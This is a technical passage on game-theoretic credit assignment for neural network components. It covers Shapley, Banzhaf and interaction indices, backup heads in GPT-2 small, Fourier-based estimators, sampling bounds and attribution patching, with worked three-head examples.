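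Belahcen and Mussard tested the method on credit data and images of handwritten digits, not on network components. The method also would not always distinguish P from B. If B makes up for a weakened P in exact proportion, the answer's strength is t_U · (t_P + t_B − t_P · t_B), which stays the same when P and B are swapped. Each dividend is split equally, and the credits are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Most of the later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested did respond in proportion, so finer steps might often add little information about backups.

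### Telling the working head from the dormant one

The upstream-first rule does not require symmetry, but it gave P and B equal credit because the graph put both heads directly after U. That graph lacks an edge from P to B. B writes nothing when the residual stream already contains the answer, so it must read P's output and be in a later layer than P. If we add the edge, the only upstream-first order is U, P, B, and the credits, in that order, become 0, 1, 0. In a network where B writes the answer and P is the spare, the edge runs from B to P, and the credits for U, P and B are 0, 0, 1.

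The order thus contains information that the eight worths lack. When a head joins in a complete upstream-first order, everything before it is intact, so its output is the same as in the intact network. No later head can compensate, because everything after it is still ablated. If the logits are a sum of the components' contributions, the head's credit is its direct effect, which can also be measured by holding later heads fixed.

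The two methods can disagree when the score is not a sum, or when other parts of the network, such as LayerNorm or MLP blocks that are not players, respond. Suppose the score is accuracy, and heads in two successive layers each write the answer strongly enough to produce it alone. The upstream-first order gives all the credit to the earlier head, although the later head also writes the answer. The method that removes one head while holding the other fixed gives both heads 0, because removing either one has no effect on accuracy.

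Shapley Flow can also distinguish P from B if its graph includes the edge between them. Suppose the output is the sum of what P and B write. If U sends its signal to P first, P writes the answer and B stays inactive. If U sends its signal to B first, B writes the answer, then P adds its own copy and turns B off. Averaging the two cases gives the credits in the right-hand column.

| Edge | Graph without P→B | Graph with P→B |
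|---|---|---|
| U→P | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| U→B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P→B | not in the graph | −1/2 |
| P→output | 1/2 | 1 |
| B→output | 1/2 | 0 |

P now gets all the credit at the output, and the negative credit on P→B shows that P suppresses B. U still gets 1 in total. This result depends on knowing that the edge exists, which can't be determined from the table of worths. A researcher could find the edge by path patching, giving B a corrupted version of P's output and checking whether B starts to write.

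Holding later heads fixed requires no such graph. It changes the game so that P and B are no longer symmetric, and even the ordinary Shapley value then gives P all the credit and U none. The game that inserts clean outputs and lets the other heads recompute gives U some credit, so its Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

In GPT-2 small, layer order can distinguish only some backup heads from the heads they replace. Backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so they cannot read what those name movers write. A rule that adds earlier layers first therefore lets these four heads join in any order, and only their measured effects can distinguish them.

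## Scores for pairs and larger sets of components

Every rule so far gives each component a single number, so circuits that work in different ways can get the same credits. The table shows three ways two heads, X and Y, can produce a behavior worth 1.

| Circuit | v({X}) | v({Y}) | v({X, Y}) | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |
| Both necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
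| Either sufficient | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |

Removing X causes a loss of ½ in the first circuit, 1 in the second and 0 in the third, but its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both ½ in all three. The pair's dividend, shown in the last column, is different in each circuit.

With more players, the interaction between two of them depends on which others are present. Given a coalition T of the others, it is

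Δ(i, j | T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

This interaction is positive if j's presence raises i's marginal contribution and negative if j's presence lowers it. In the three-head example, the interaction of P and B is 0 without U and −1 with U. The interaction of U and P is 1 without B and 0 with B. An interaction index combines a pair's interactions into one score, much as a value combines a component's marginal contributions. For larger sets, the indices use the same kind of alternating sum.

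### Four indices

The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single player, adds the players in random order, and averages the pair's interaction over the coalitions that can precede it. A coalition of t other players has weight t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!. With three heads, both possible coalitions have weight ½, so the pair P and B gets −½ and the pair U and P gets ½.

The Banzhaf interaction index gives all coalitions equal weight. With three players this makes no difference, so the pair scores are the same.

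*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) adds players one at a time and measures each pair's interaction given the players that precede both, averaged over all orders. The interaction between P and B is −1 when U precedes both, which happens in a third of the orders, and 0 otherwise, so the pair gets −1/3. The interaction between U and P is 0 in the third of the orders where B precedes both, and 1 in the rest, so that pair gets 2/3. If pairs are the largest sets reported, each single head's score is its worth when it works alone.

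Faith-Shap (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses the scores that best predict the coalitions' worths. The prediction for a coalition is the sum of the scores of all the single players and pairs in it. The predictions must be exact for the empty and full coalitions, and the fit gives more weight to very small and very large coalitions than to medium-sized ones.

| Index | U | P | B | U, P | U, B | P, B | Total |
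|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 7/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

All four agree with the wiring, in which U is in series with each writer and the two writers can replace each other. The dividend of {P, B} is 0, so it does not show that P and B can replace each other. The indices do, because they pass part of the triple's dividend of −1 down to its pairs. None of the indices shows which writer is dormant, since they are computed only from the worths.

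The indices differ in how much of a larger set's dividend each pair inside it receives.

| Index | Set of t players | 3 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/(t − 1) | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(t−2) | 1/2 | 1/256 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 1/3 | 1/45 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 6/(t(t + 1)) | 1/2 | 3/55 |

### The axioms that separate them

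Linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the rule that a player without influence gets nothing leave only the Shapley value when we score single players. Tsai and colleagues point out that the same axioms, extended to sets, no longer leave a single index. Each index therefore needs something more:

- **Recursion:** the score of i and j is i's value when j is always present minus i's value when j is always absent. Starting from the Shapley value, this gives the Shapley interaction index, and starting from the Banzhaf value, it gives the Banzhaf interaction index. Neither is efficient.
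- **Interaction distribution:** if a behavior needs every member of a set T and nothing else, smaller sets inside T get 0 unless they have the largest size reported. Together with efficiency, this gives Shapley–Taylor.
- **Faithfulness:** the scores must be the best fit to the worths under some weighting of coalitions. With efficiency this gives Faith-Shap, and with a merging condition instead it gives a Banzhaf version.

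In the example, P's Shapley value is 0 if B always runs and ½ if B never does, so recursion gives the pair P and B a score of −½. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* replaces recursion with the requirement that, if some players are useless unless all of them are present, their joint score must equal the value they would get if merged into one player. When we split P into two neurons that are both necessary, their Shapley interaction score is ½ − ⅓ = 1/6, which is the Shapley value of the undivided P.

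One drawback of the efficient indices, noted in *SHAP-IQ* (2023), is that their scores change with the largest set size we choose to report.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index exaggerates interactions. If ten players are all necessary for a worth of 1, the scores of the 45 pairs add up to 5. In a majority game where any two of three players are enough, the index gives every pair 0, while Shapley–Taylor gives every pair 1/3, which they find more sensible. But the 0 is an average of +1 when the third player is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley–Taylor score is positive because it gives the first case twice the weight of the second, so it doesn't show that the pair is redundant when the third player is present.

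Tsai and colleagues criticize Shapley–Taylor using a game with eleven workers. A worker alone produces nothing. A larger group produces 1 per worker, minus 0.2 per pair because workers get in each other's way. Shapley–Taylor gives 0 to every worker and every pair, because a lone worker produces nothing and the full group's losses cancel its gains. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each worker and −0.191 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 built into the game.

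This second objection matters more for networks. Shapley–Taylor's score for a single head is the head's effect when every other player is ablated, the condition least likely to resemble normal operation. Faith-Shap seems the better choice when the scores should add up to the behavior. For finding out only whether two heads help or replace each other, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are simpler, and their values don't depend on the largest set size reported.

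### When the signs reverse

Like dividends, pair scores usually change sign if a study measures the damage from removing components.

| Pair | Shapley interaction, worth | Shapley interaction, damage | Shapley–Taylor, worth | Shapley–Taylor, damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, P (in series) | 1/2 | −1/2 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| P, B (substitutes) | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

Serial dependence is therefore positive in one convention and negative in the other. Pairwise scores from the Banzhaf interaction index and order-2 Faith-Shap also change only in sign, but Shapley–Taylor scores change in size too, because that index weights small and large coalitions differently. Banzhaf and Faith-Shap scores for triples keep their sign.

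The sign of an interaction score is easy to misread. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ablates attention heads and certain MLP components separately and together, then subtracts the two separate effects from the joint one. It interprets a positive result as coupling and a negative one as redundancy. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806, or about 24%, smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the paper calls pronounced redundancy. But components in series produce a joint effect smaller than the sum, while components that back each other up produce a larger one. The result is a single unreplicated measurement, and it fits heads that feed the MLP components at least as well as it fits two routes to the same answer.

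Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, describes positive dividends as synergy but writes the formula for pairs with the opposite sign from the general formula. The pair scores then equal mutual information, so a large positive score means that two heads carry much the same information.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) first defines a set as the masked inputs and soon afterwards as the inputs that are kept. Recording the model's output, not the damage, as a function of the masked set instead of the kept set would change the sign of single scores but not of pair scores. A paper can avoid all this confusion by stating what its scores would be for two components in series.

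### Three-way XOR

Even when their signs are right, pair scores can misrepresent an interaction among three components. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for XOR, a function of three random bits that outputs 1 if an odd number of bits are 1. The players are the bits, and any bit outside the coalition takes a random value. If any bit is random, the output averages ½, so every coalition except the full one has worth ½. The full coalition's worth is the correct answer, 0 or 1. Apart from the baseline of ½, the only nonzero dividend is the triple's, +½ if the answer is 1 and −½ if it is 0.

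A more ordinary example is three heads in series, all of them necessary. Their only nonzero dividend is also that of the triple.

The theorem implies that Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and a high-order variant of the Shapley interaction index give every pair a score of 0, which hides the interaction. It also implies that the ordinary Shapley interaction index and several related indices give every pair ½ · (±½) = ±¼, which makes it look as if each pair interacted on its own.

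The first half of the theorem needs a correction. Its proof assumes that a pair's score depends only on the dividends of pairs and smaller sets. This is true of Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap if they also score triples. If they stop at pairs, the triple's dividend contributes to the pairs' scores, and the formulas of Dhamdhere, Tsai and their colleagues give ±1/6 for Shapley–Taylor and ±1/4 for Faith-Shap.

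The choice of metric also partly explains why the sign changes. The three bits are equally indispensable whether the answer is 0 or 1, but because the worth is the model's output, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair −¼ in one case and +¼ in the other. If the worth were the reduction in the model's error, every pair would get +¼ on every input.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

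Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers for each component instead of one. Let L(C) be the model's error when only the coalition C is present. The gain from adding component i is

gain(i | C) = L(C) − L(C with i).

They then define

unique(i) = the smallest gain over all coalitions C,

redundant(i) = gain(i | no others) − the smallest gain,

synergistic(i) = the largest gain − gain(i | no others).

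The three parts add up to the largest gain. In the XOR game, adding a bit produces no gain unless both other bits are present, in which case the gain is ½, so the bit's parts are 0, 0 and ½. On a synthetic task with known roles, the estimated unique parts correlated at 0.98 with the true ones.

However, these parts are computed from the same ranges that did not distinguish the three heads. With 1 minus the worth as the error, every head gets 0, 0 and 1. P and B are perfect substitutes, but they appear purely synergistic because neither achieves anything alone, and under this definition only a component that can achieve something alone can show redundancy. If U always ran and were not a player, P and B would get 0, 1 and 0.

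The version for pairs works better:

synergy(i, j) = the largest value of Δ(i, j | C), or 0 if none is positive,

redundancy(i, j) = the largest value of −Δ(i, j | C), or 0 if none is positive.

U and P get a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 0, and P and B get the reverse. In the majority game, every pair gets 1 for both, whereas the Shapley interaction index was 0. Aghilar and colleagues computed these two scores for pairs of heads in their ten-head IOI game.

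Each of the two extreme scores comes from a single coalition, in which the damaged network may behave strangely. The largest of many noisy measurements also tends to be too large. The signed index is an average and so is less sensitive to both problems, so it makes sense to report it next to the two extremes.

### Reporting triples as well

An obvious reply to the theorem is to report triples too. At order 3, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair of bits 0 and the triple ±½, which fully describes the XOR game. This refutes the claim that signed scores inherently cannot represent such an interaction. The dividends of all sets carry the same information as the worths, so one can compute the unique, redundant and synergistic parts from the dividends, but cannot compute the dividends from those parts. Aghilar and colleagues describe the theorem as an exact failure in one kind of game, not a universal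 impossibility.

A list of scores that stops at triples would fail on a four-way XOR, just as a list of pairs fails on the three-way one. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the largest sets reported always absorb the effects of larger ones, though less so as the limit on set size rises. But raising the limit quickly lengthens the list. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million sets of four. High-order scores can also be hard to interpret. In the majority game, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the triple has −2, a number that Dhamdhere and colleagues call non-intuitive. A report with three parts per head is much shorter, but it doesn't show which other heads a head is synergistic with.

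### Interactions on a graph

When a researcher has a graph of which components can work together, they can use the Myerson–Taylor index, which applies the Shapley–Taylor formula to Myerson's restricted game. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* proves that it is the only index with five properties. Two are linearity and interaction distribution, and the other three are graph versions of familiar axioms. The credits within each connected part add up to that part's worth. A component that adds only its own worth to every connected set has no interactions. Changing one connected set's worth changes the credits of all its subsets of the same size by the same amount.

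With the links U–P and U–B, the restricted game equals the measured one, so the scores are again 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. With the links U–P and P–B, the pair of U and P gets 1 and the other pairs get 0. The redundancy between P and B no longer shows in the scores because this graph doesn't link U and B, so the restricted game discards the measured value of U and B together.

The Myerson–Taylor index does well when the graph is part of the data. On two synthetic tasks where the right answer was a connected pattern planted in a larger graph, replacing Shapley–Taylor with Myerson–Taylor raised the overlap with that pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.71 to 0.86 and from 0.64 to 0.83. The method was also given the number of nodes to select. The index would add little for attention heads, because the residual stream connects almost every coalition.

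### One representation for all the scores

A researcher does not have to measure each index separately. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues represent the worths by a Fourier transform, which gives every set T a coefficient F(T):

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T), summed over all sets T,

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S), summed over all coalitions S.

The coefficient compares coalitions that contain an even number of T's members with those that contain an odd number. For the three heads, the coefficients are:

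| Set | none | U | P | B | U, P | U, B | P, B | U, P, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3/8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 |

The other scores follow by arithmetic:

- The Banzhaf value of i is −2F({i}), so U gets 3/4.
- The Banzhaf interaction score of T is (−2)^|T| · F(T), so P and B get 4 · (−1/8) = −1/2. The conversion table of Butler and colleagues prints −2F(T), which is correct only for single players.
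- The Shapley value of i is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all sets T of odd size that contain i. U gets −2 · (−3/8 + 1/24) = 2/3.
- The Shapley interaction score of a pair is 4 times the sum of F(T)/(|T| − 1) over all sets T of even size that contain the pair. P and B get −1/2 again.
- The dividend of T is (−2)^|T| times the sum of F over T and every set that contains it. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores follow from the dividends.

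The formula for the Shapley value also shows that individual credits do not depend on the Fourier coefficients of pairs or of any other sets of even size.

One could fit dividends directly, but they are more sensitive to noise than Fourier coefficients. The dividend of a ten-player set adds and subtracts the worths of its 1,024 subsets, so the errors accumulate, while a Fourier coefficient averages over all the measurements. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier method based on dividends failed in practice for this reason.

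SPEX was designed for inputs such as the words of a review, and it assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses the masks so that the measurements give sums of coefficients, most of which contain at most one large term. Shifting the masks flips that term's sign in a pattern that identifies which set it belongs to, and an error-correcting code keeps the pattern readable despite noise. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds the interaction between "never" and "fails", whereas single-word scores are positive for both words. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, but needs some 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs.

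ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many runs as its predecessor, SPEX. It relies on the fact that when a set has a large coefficient in a language model, its subsets usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one member from a top set were also top sets. Decision trees are good at learning such functions, so ProxySPEX fits a series of small trees to the results of random masks and computes the coefficients exactly from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full fit. The method does worse when large sets matter and their subsets do not. Three-way XOR is an example, since its only nonzero Fourier coefficient apart from the baseline is the one for all three components.

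Scores derived this way are only as accurate as the fit. ProxySPEX includes each component with probability ½, which suits Banzhaf scores. But Shapley values give much of their weight to nearly empty and nearly complete networks, where the fit has to extrapolate.

### Attention heads in Llama

ProxySPEX, an interaction model, beat a linear fit at pruning the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each group of three layers (96 heads), Butler and colleagues measured accuracy on 120 history questions with 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then found the subset that each model predicted would be best at a given size and tested it on the other 111 questions.

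Both models had the same measurements, so ProxySPEX's advantage must come from the interactions or from the way the trees fit them. The advantage held at all three sizes in every group, but there are so few test questions that one answer changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point.

Butler and colleagues measured how much interactions matter by squaring the coefficients and dividing the total into single-head effects, interactions within a layer and interactions between layers. The share from interactions within a layer grows with depth, even though heads in the same layer can't receive one another's output. These heads must therefore interact through something downstream, such as a later component that receives both outputs or the step from logits to a right or wrong answer.

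Part of the effect may come from the ablation itself. After setting some heads to zero, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate, doubling their output if half were left. Removing one head therefore changes the output of every other head in its layer, which creates interactions within layers even if the original network has none. They scaled heads at every depth, so the scaling doesn't obviously explain why the share grows, but repeating the experiment without it would show how much it matters. Squaring removes the signs, so we can't tell from the shares whether heads in the deeper layers mostly cooperate or mostly duplicate one another.

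## Computing and approximating the values

All the rules so far are formulas over the worths of coalitions, so the computation they take depends mostly on how many coalitions a researcher has to measure. A convenient unit of computation is the forward pass, one run of the network on one prompt. Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values for n components require measuring 2ⁿ coalitions, with one pass per prompt for each. The ten-head IOI game has 1,024 coalitions, and Aghilar and colleagues measured them on five samples of 30 prompts, which took 153,600 passes. The 12 heads of a single GPT-2 small layer have 4,096 coalitions, and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. For games much larger than ten or twenty players, researchers have to estimate the values or find structure that lets them skip most coalitions.

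### Sampling random orders

The usual estimate of the Shapley value averages over a random sample of the n! orders:

1. Draw a random order of the components.
2. Ablate all of them and record the score.
3. Restore them one at a time in that order, recording the score after each step.
4. Credit each component with the change it caused.
5. Repeat for m orders and average each component's credits.

Evaluating one order of the components takes n + 1 passes and gives a marginal contribution for every component. These contributions add up to v(N) in each order, so the estimates do too.

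Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value*, bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements can stray from the true mean. If a component's marginal contributions all lie in an interval of width r, the chance that its estimate is off by ε or more is at most

2 · exp(−2mε²/r²).

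Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for m gives m ≥ r² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). That covers one component. The chance that at least one of n estimates is off is at most the sum of the n separate chances, so to cover them all we replace δ with δ/n:

m ≥ r² · ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²).

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. Later formulas in the same paper give far smaller sample sizes, but they mistakenly divide by m one extra time.

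Take all 144 heads on the IOI task. Let the worth on a prompt be 1 if the right name has the higher logit and 0 otherwise, and use a new random prompt for each order. Additivity allows this. Each marginal contribution is −1, 0 or 1, so r = 2. To get every head within 0.05 with 95% confidence, we need

m ≥ 4 · ln(5,760) / 0.005 ≈ 6,927 orders,

or about a million forward passes at 145 per order. That is affordable for a model this small, but the precision is poor. The credits add up to at most 1, so the average head gets at most 0.007, and an error of 0.05 is seven times that. An error of 0.005 would take 100 million passes.

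The bound assumes the worst case, so the actual error can be smaller. The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by √m. If a head changes the answer in 1% of orders, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the standard error after 6,927 orders is about 0.001. The standard error differs between heads, so it makes sense to report the measured value next to each credit.

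Tarkowski and colleagues also tried measuring the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and sampling only the rest. This did better than plain sampling in games with 15 players. It would probably help less with 144 heads, because the simplest version requires measuring 290 coalitions and covers only two of the 144 coalition sizes exactly.

### Concentrating on the top components

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, so evaluating even one removal order takes a lot of computation. Ghorbani and Zou remove filters in random order and stop once performance falls below a threshold at which they consider the network to have stopped working. They assign the remaining filters in that order a contribution of zero. This reduced the computation nearly tenfold.

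A bandit algorithm, which decides which of many uncertain options to sample next, reduced the number of samples by about another factor of ten. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every filter's value. In each round it samples only the filters whose intervals contain the current 100th-largest estimate, and it stops when no interval does. On the smaller face classifier, plain sampling used around 100,000 samples per filter, while most filters needed fewer than 10,000 with the bandit. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

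The number of passes may fall by less than the number of samples. A complete order yields n contributions from n + 1 passes, but a contribution measured by itself takes two passes, so reducing the samples tenfold may reduce the passes only fivefold.

Truncation is riskier for attention heads than for image filters. It assumes that once removals have destroyed a network's performance, removing more components won't change it. In the IOI task, the heads outside the circuit reduce performance when added to an empty network, and truncation could replace much of that effect with zero.

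### One coalition, every Banzhaf estimate

The Banzhaf value can be estimated with less computation. Each component is switched on with probability ½, as in the linear fits to random ablations, and the estimate of i's value is the average score with i on minus the average score with i off.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022), which assigns values to training examples instead of components, calls this maximum sample reuse. A run with only U and P on counts toward the "on" average for U and P and the "off" average for B. The direct method draws separate coalitions for each component and measures each coalition with and without that component. According to *Data Banzhaf*, reuse cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of n.

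For scores between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most about 1/√m, so 10,000 coalitions are enough to estimate the values of all 144 heads to within about 0.01. But this error doesn't shrink for heads with small effects. A head that does nothing has a marginal contribution of exactly 0 in every random order, but under sample reuse its two averages differ by chance because they come from coalitions with different other heads on.

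Fitting a linear model to the same runs removes much of this noise, since the model accounts for the other heads. If effects add up and the scores contain no noise, a regression on n + 1 suitable coalitions is exact. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) also measures each random coalition together with its complement. This helps because the Fourier term for a set with an even number of members is the same in a coalition and in its complement, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Interactions between pairs therefore add no noise to the individual credits.

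The constrained linear fit for the Shapley value needs unequal weights. Drawing coalitions of size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)) produces these weights. With n = 144 heads, a draw is then 36 times as likely to have one working head as to have 72.

A more flexible version fits a model whose values are easy to compute, then samples only what the model gets wrong. By additivity,

φ(v) = φ(model) + φ(v − model).

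The sampling error now depends on the remaining difference between the fitted model and the network. Even a mediocre model introduces no bias if the runs used for the correction are separate from those used for fitting. *TN-SHAP-G* attributes this principle to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) and compares it with ProxySPEX, which fits decision trees.

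### Games that need fewer coalitions

Restricting which components can join a coalition together sometimes makes exact values feasible to compute. The number of coalitions to evaluate depends mostly on the orders in which components may be added. Exact upstream-first credits for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small require 49,141 coalitions, fewer than the 65,536 that the plain Shapley value requires for 16 heads.

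Grouping helps less unless the groups are small. With the 12 layers as groups, computing the Owen values of all 144 heads takes about 100 million coalitions. Small games played separately inside each component take far fewer. *Circuit Fingerprints* uses the query, key and value channels of each head as players, which takes eight coalitions per head, or 1,152 for the whole model.

For the Myerson value, only connected coalitions matter. Tarkowski and colleagues, in their review of network centrality, describe an algorithm by Oskar Skibski and colleagues that visits each of them once. It grows a connected set by considering one neighbor at a time and splits the search in two: one branch includes the neighbor and the other excludes it for good. If a connected set S has k neighbors outside it, then

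- each member of S gains v(S) · (|S| − 1)! · k! / (|S| + k)!
- each neighbor of S loses v(S) · |S|! · (k − 1)! / (|S| + k)!

With the links U–P and U–B, the set {U, P} has worth 1 and one neighbor, B, so U and P gain 1/6 each and B loses 1/3. Likewise, for the set {U, B}, U and B gain 1/6 each and P loses 1/3. Each head gains 1/3 from the full set. The totals are 2/3 for U and 1/6 each for P and B, as before.

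How much this saves depends on the graph. A chain of 144 players has only 10,440 connected coalitions, but for a transformer's heads the algorithm saves almost nothing because nearly all coalitions are connected. A sparse graph can also make sampling harder. In a five-player example from Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues, a coalition is worth the square of its size, and one central player links the other four. A player contributes between 1 and 9 without the graph, but the central player can contribute up to 21 with it, because the other four are disconnected and worth only 4 in total until it joins. The range of its contributions grows from 8 to 20, which increases the required sample by a factor of about six.

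### Tensor-network surrogates

*TN-SHAP-G*, published in June 2026, learns a compressed version of the whole table of worths. It gives each player a small array of numbers and connects the arrays of players that are neighbors in a graph. Multiplying the connected arrays together reproduces the worth of any coalition, at least approximately. The size of each connection limits how much information about interactions can pass between its two sides. After training on a modest number of measured coalitions, this surrogate yields Shapley values and interaction scores without running the original model again.

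If the surrogate is within ε of the true worth for every coalition, each marginal contribution is within 2ε of its true value, and so is the Shapley value, which is their average. In small molecules, the surrogate needed about 50 model runs to match the exact values closely, compared with 500 for sampling random orders.

The surrogate also computed Myerson values on a 14-node graph in 0.76 seconds, against 168.9 seconds for the exact calculation, with very similar results (a cosine similarity of 0.988, where 1 means identical up to scale). However, the 0.76 seconds appears to exclude training. In a separate timing test on molecules with up to 20 atoms, the surrogate took an average of 198 seconds for a single explanation, including training, while an exact method that exploits the locality of graph neural networks took 12. Using the same surrogate 50 times took 301 seconds in total, against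 579 for the exact method. A less compute-intensive training setup took about 4 seconds per molecule.

This works in large part because of locality. On a transformer for molecules, where any atom can attend to any other, the similarity to exact Shapley values fell to 0.915, even after tuning. *TN-SHAP-G* does not test attention heads in a language model, which are at least as densely connected.

### The multilinear extension

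Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that several of these rules are readings of one function. Suppose each component i is on with its own probability z_i, independently of the rest. The multilinear extension f is the expected worth:

f(z) = Σ v(S) · Π z_i · Π (1 − z_j), summed over all coalitions S, with i running over S and j over the other components.

Write u, p and b for the probabilities of the three heads. The answer appears if U is on and at least one of P and B is on, so

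f = u(p + b − pb).

As a function of any one probability, f is a straight line. Its slope is therefore the component's expected marginal contribution:

∂f/∂u = p + b − pb,

∂f/∂p = u(1 − b),

∂f/∂b = u(1 − p).

| Where we take the slopes | U | P | B | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Single removal |
| (½, ½, ½) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Banzhaf |
| Average over (t, t, t), t from 0 to 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Shapley |

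For the last row, U gets ∫(2t − t²)dt = 2/3, and P and B each get ∫(t − t²)dt = 1/6. Differentiating once with respect to each of two components gives their interaction. For P and B, ∂²f/∂p∂b = −u, which averages −1/2 along the diagonal, the same as their Shapley interaction score.

The diagonal gives another way to estimate a component's Shapley value by sampling. For each sample, we draw a random t between 0 and 1, switch on each of the other components with probability t, and measure the component's marginal contribution. The expected contribution is the Shapley value. But computing f exactly at a point such as (½, ½, ½) still requires the value of every coalition.

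### Blending activations

A network can also be partly on in a different sense, where each head writes a blend of its ablated output and its current output, with a share z_i of the current one. The resulting score is g(z). When every z_i is 0 or 1, g equals the worth of a coalition, just as f does. At other values, f and g can differ. At (½, ½, ½), f averages the scores of eight networks whose heads are fully on or off, while g is the score of one network in which every head writes an even blend. The advantage of g is that it takes less compute. A single forward pass measures it, and one backward pass, which works back from the score through the layers, gives its slopes for all components at once.

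Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for a model's inputs, puts g in place of f in the diagonal formula:

credit of i = ∫ ∂g/∂z_i dt, taken at (t, …, t) as t runs from 0 to 1.

Economists call this the Aumann–Shapley value. If we cut every component into more and more equal slices and add up the Shapley values of each component's slices, the totals approach it. The credits still add up to v(N), but they depend on how the network behaves when components are at partial strength.

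Suppose P and B each write with strength proportional to their share, and the answer saturates at full strength, so that g = u · min(1, p + b). The eight worths are unchanged. Along the diagonal, increasing P and B has no effect once each reaches half strength, so integrated gradients gives 3/4 to U and 1/8 each to P and B. If instead B makes up for a weakened P in exact proportion, then g = u(p + b − pb), which is f itself, and integrated gradients gives the Shapley values, as it does whenever the score is linear in each component's share with the others held fixed. If the components' effects also add up, all the slopes are constant and a single gradient gives the Shapley, Banzhaf and single-removal scores together.

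### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, takes the gradient at only one point. If a component has activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, it estimates the effect of the swap as

(a′ − a) · ∇M(a),

where M is the score. This approximates a single ablation, so even a perfect estimate would give P and B no credit. The edge version (EAP) takes the gradient at the receiving component's input and scores every connection. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Testing them one by one takes a forward pass each, while EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them.

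A component's gradient can be zero even though the component matters. If U's signal is twice as strong as P needs, weakening it slightly doesn't change the answer, but removing it does. *AtP* (2024) finds this problem in saturated attention and addresses it by computing the exact attention weights when patching queries and keys. It also finds that when a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can hide the component. The method exposes such components by randomly dropping parts of the gradient. Finally, it patches random subsets of the low-scoring components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

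Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later parts of the network respond to the swap. With δ = a′ − a, the error is

½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A second backward pass gives the first term without computing the whole matrix. If this term is large relative to the original estimate, the estimate is unreliable. Previous-token head 4.11 of GPT-2 small ranks 7th on the IOI task by actual patching but only 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moves it to 12th.

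A large swap can make the correction overshoot. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the correction raised the error on the top five components from 22% to 47%, but splitting the swap into five steps lowered the error to 18%. In models with 8 billion or more parameters, the simple correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Running integrated gradients separately for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days.

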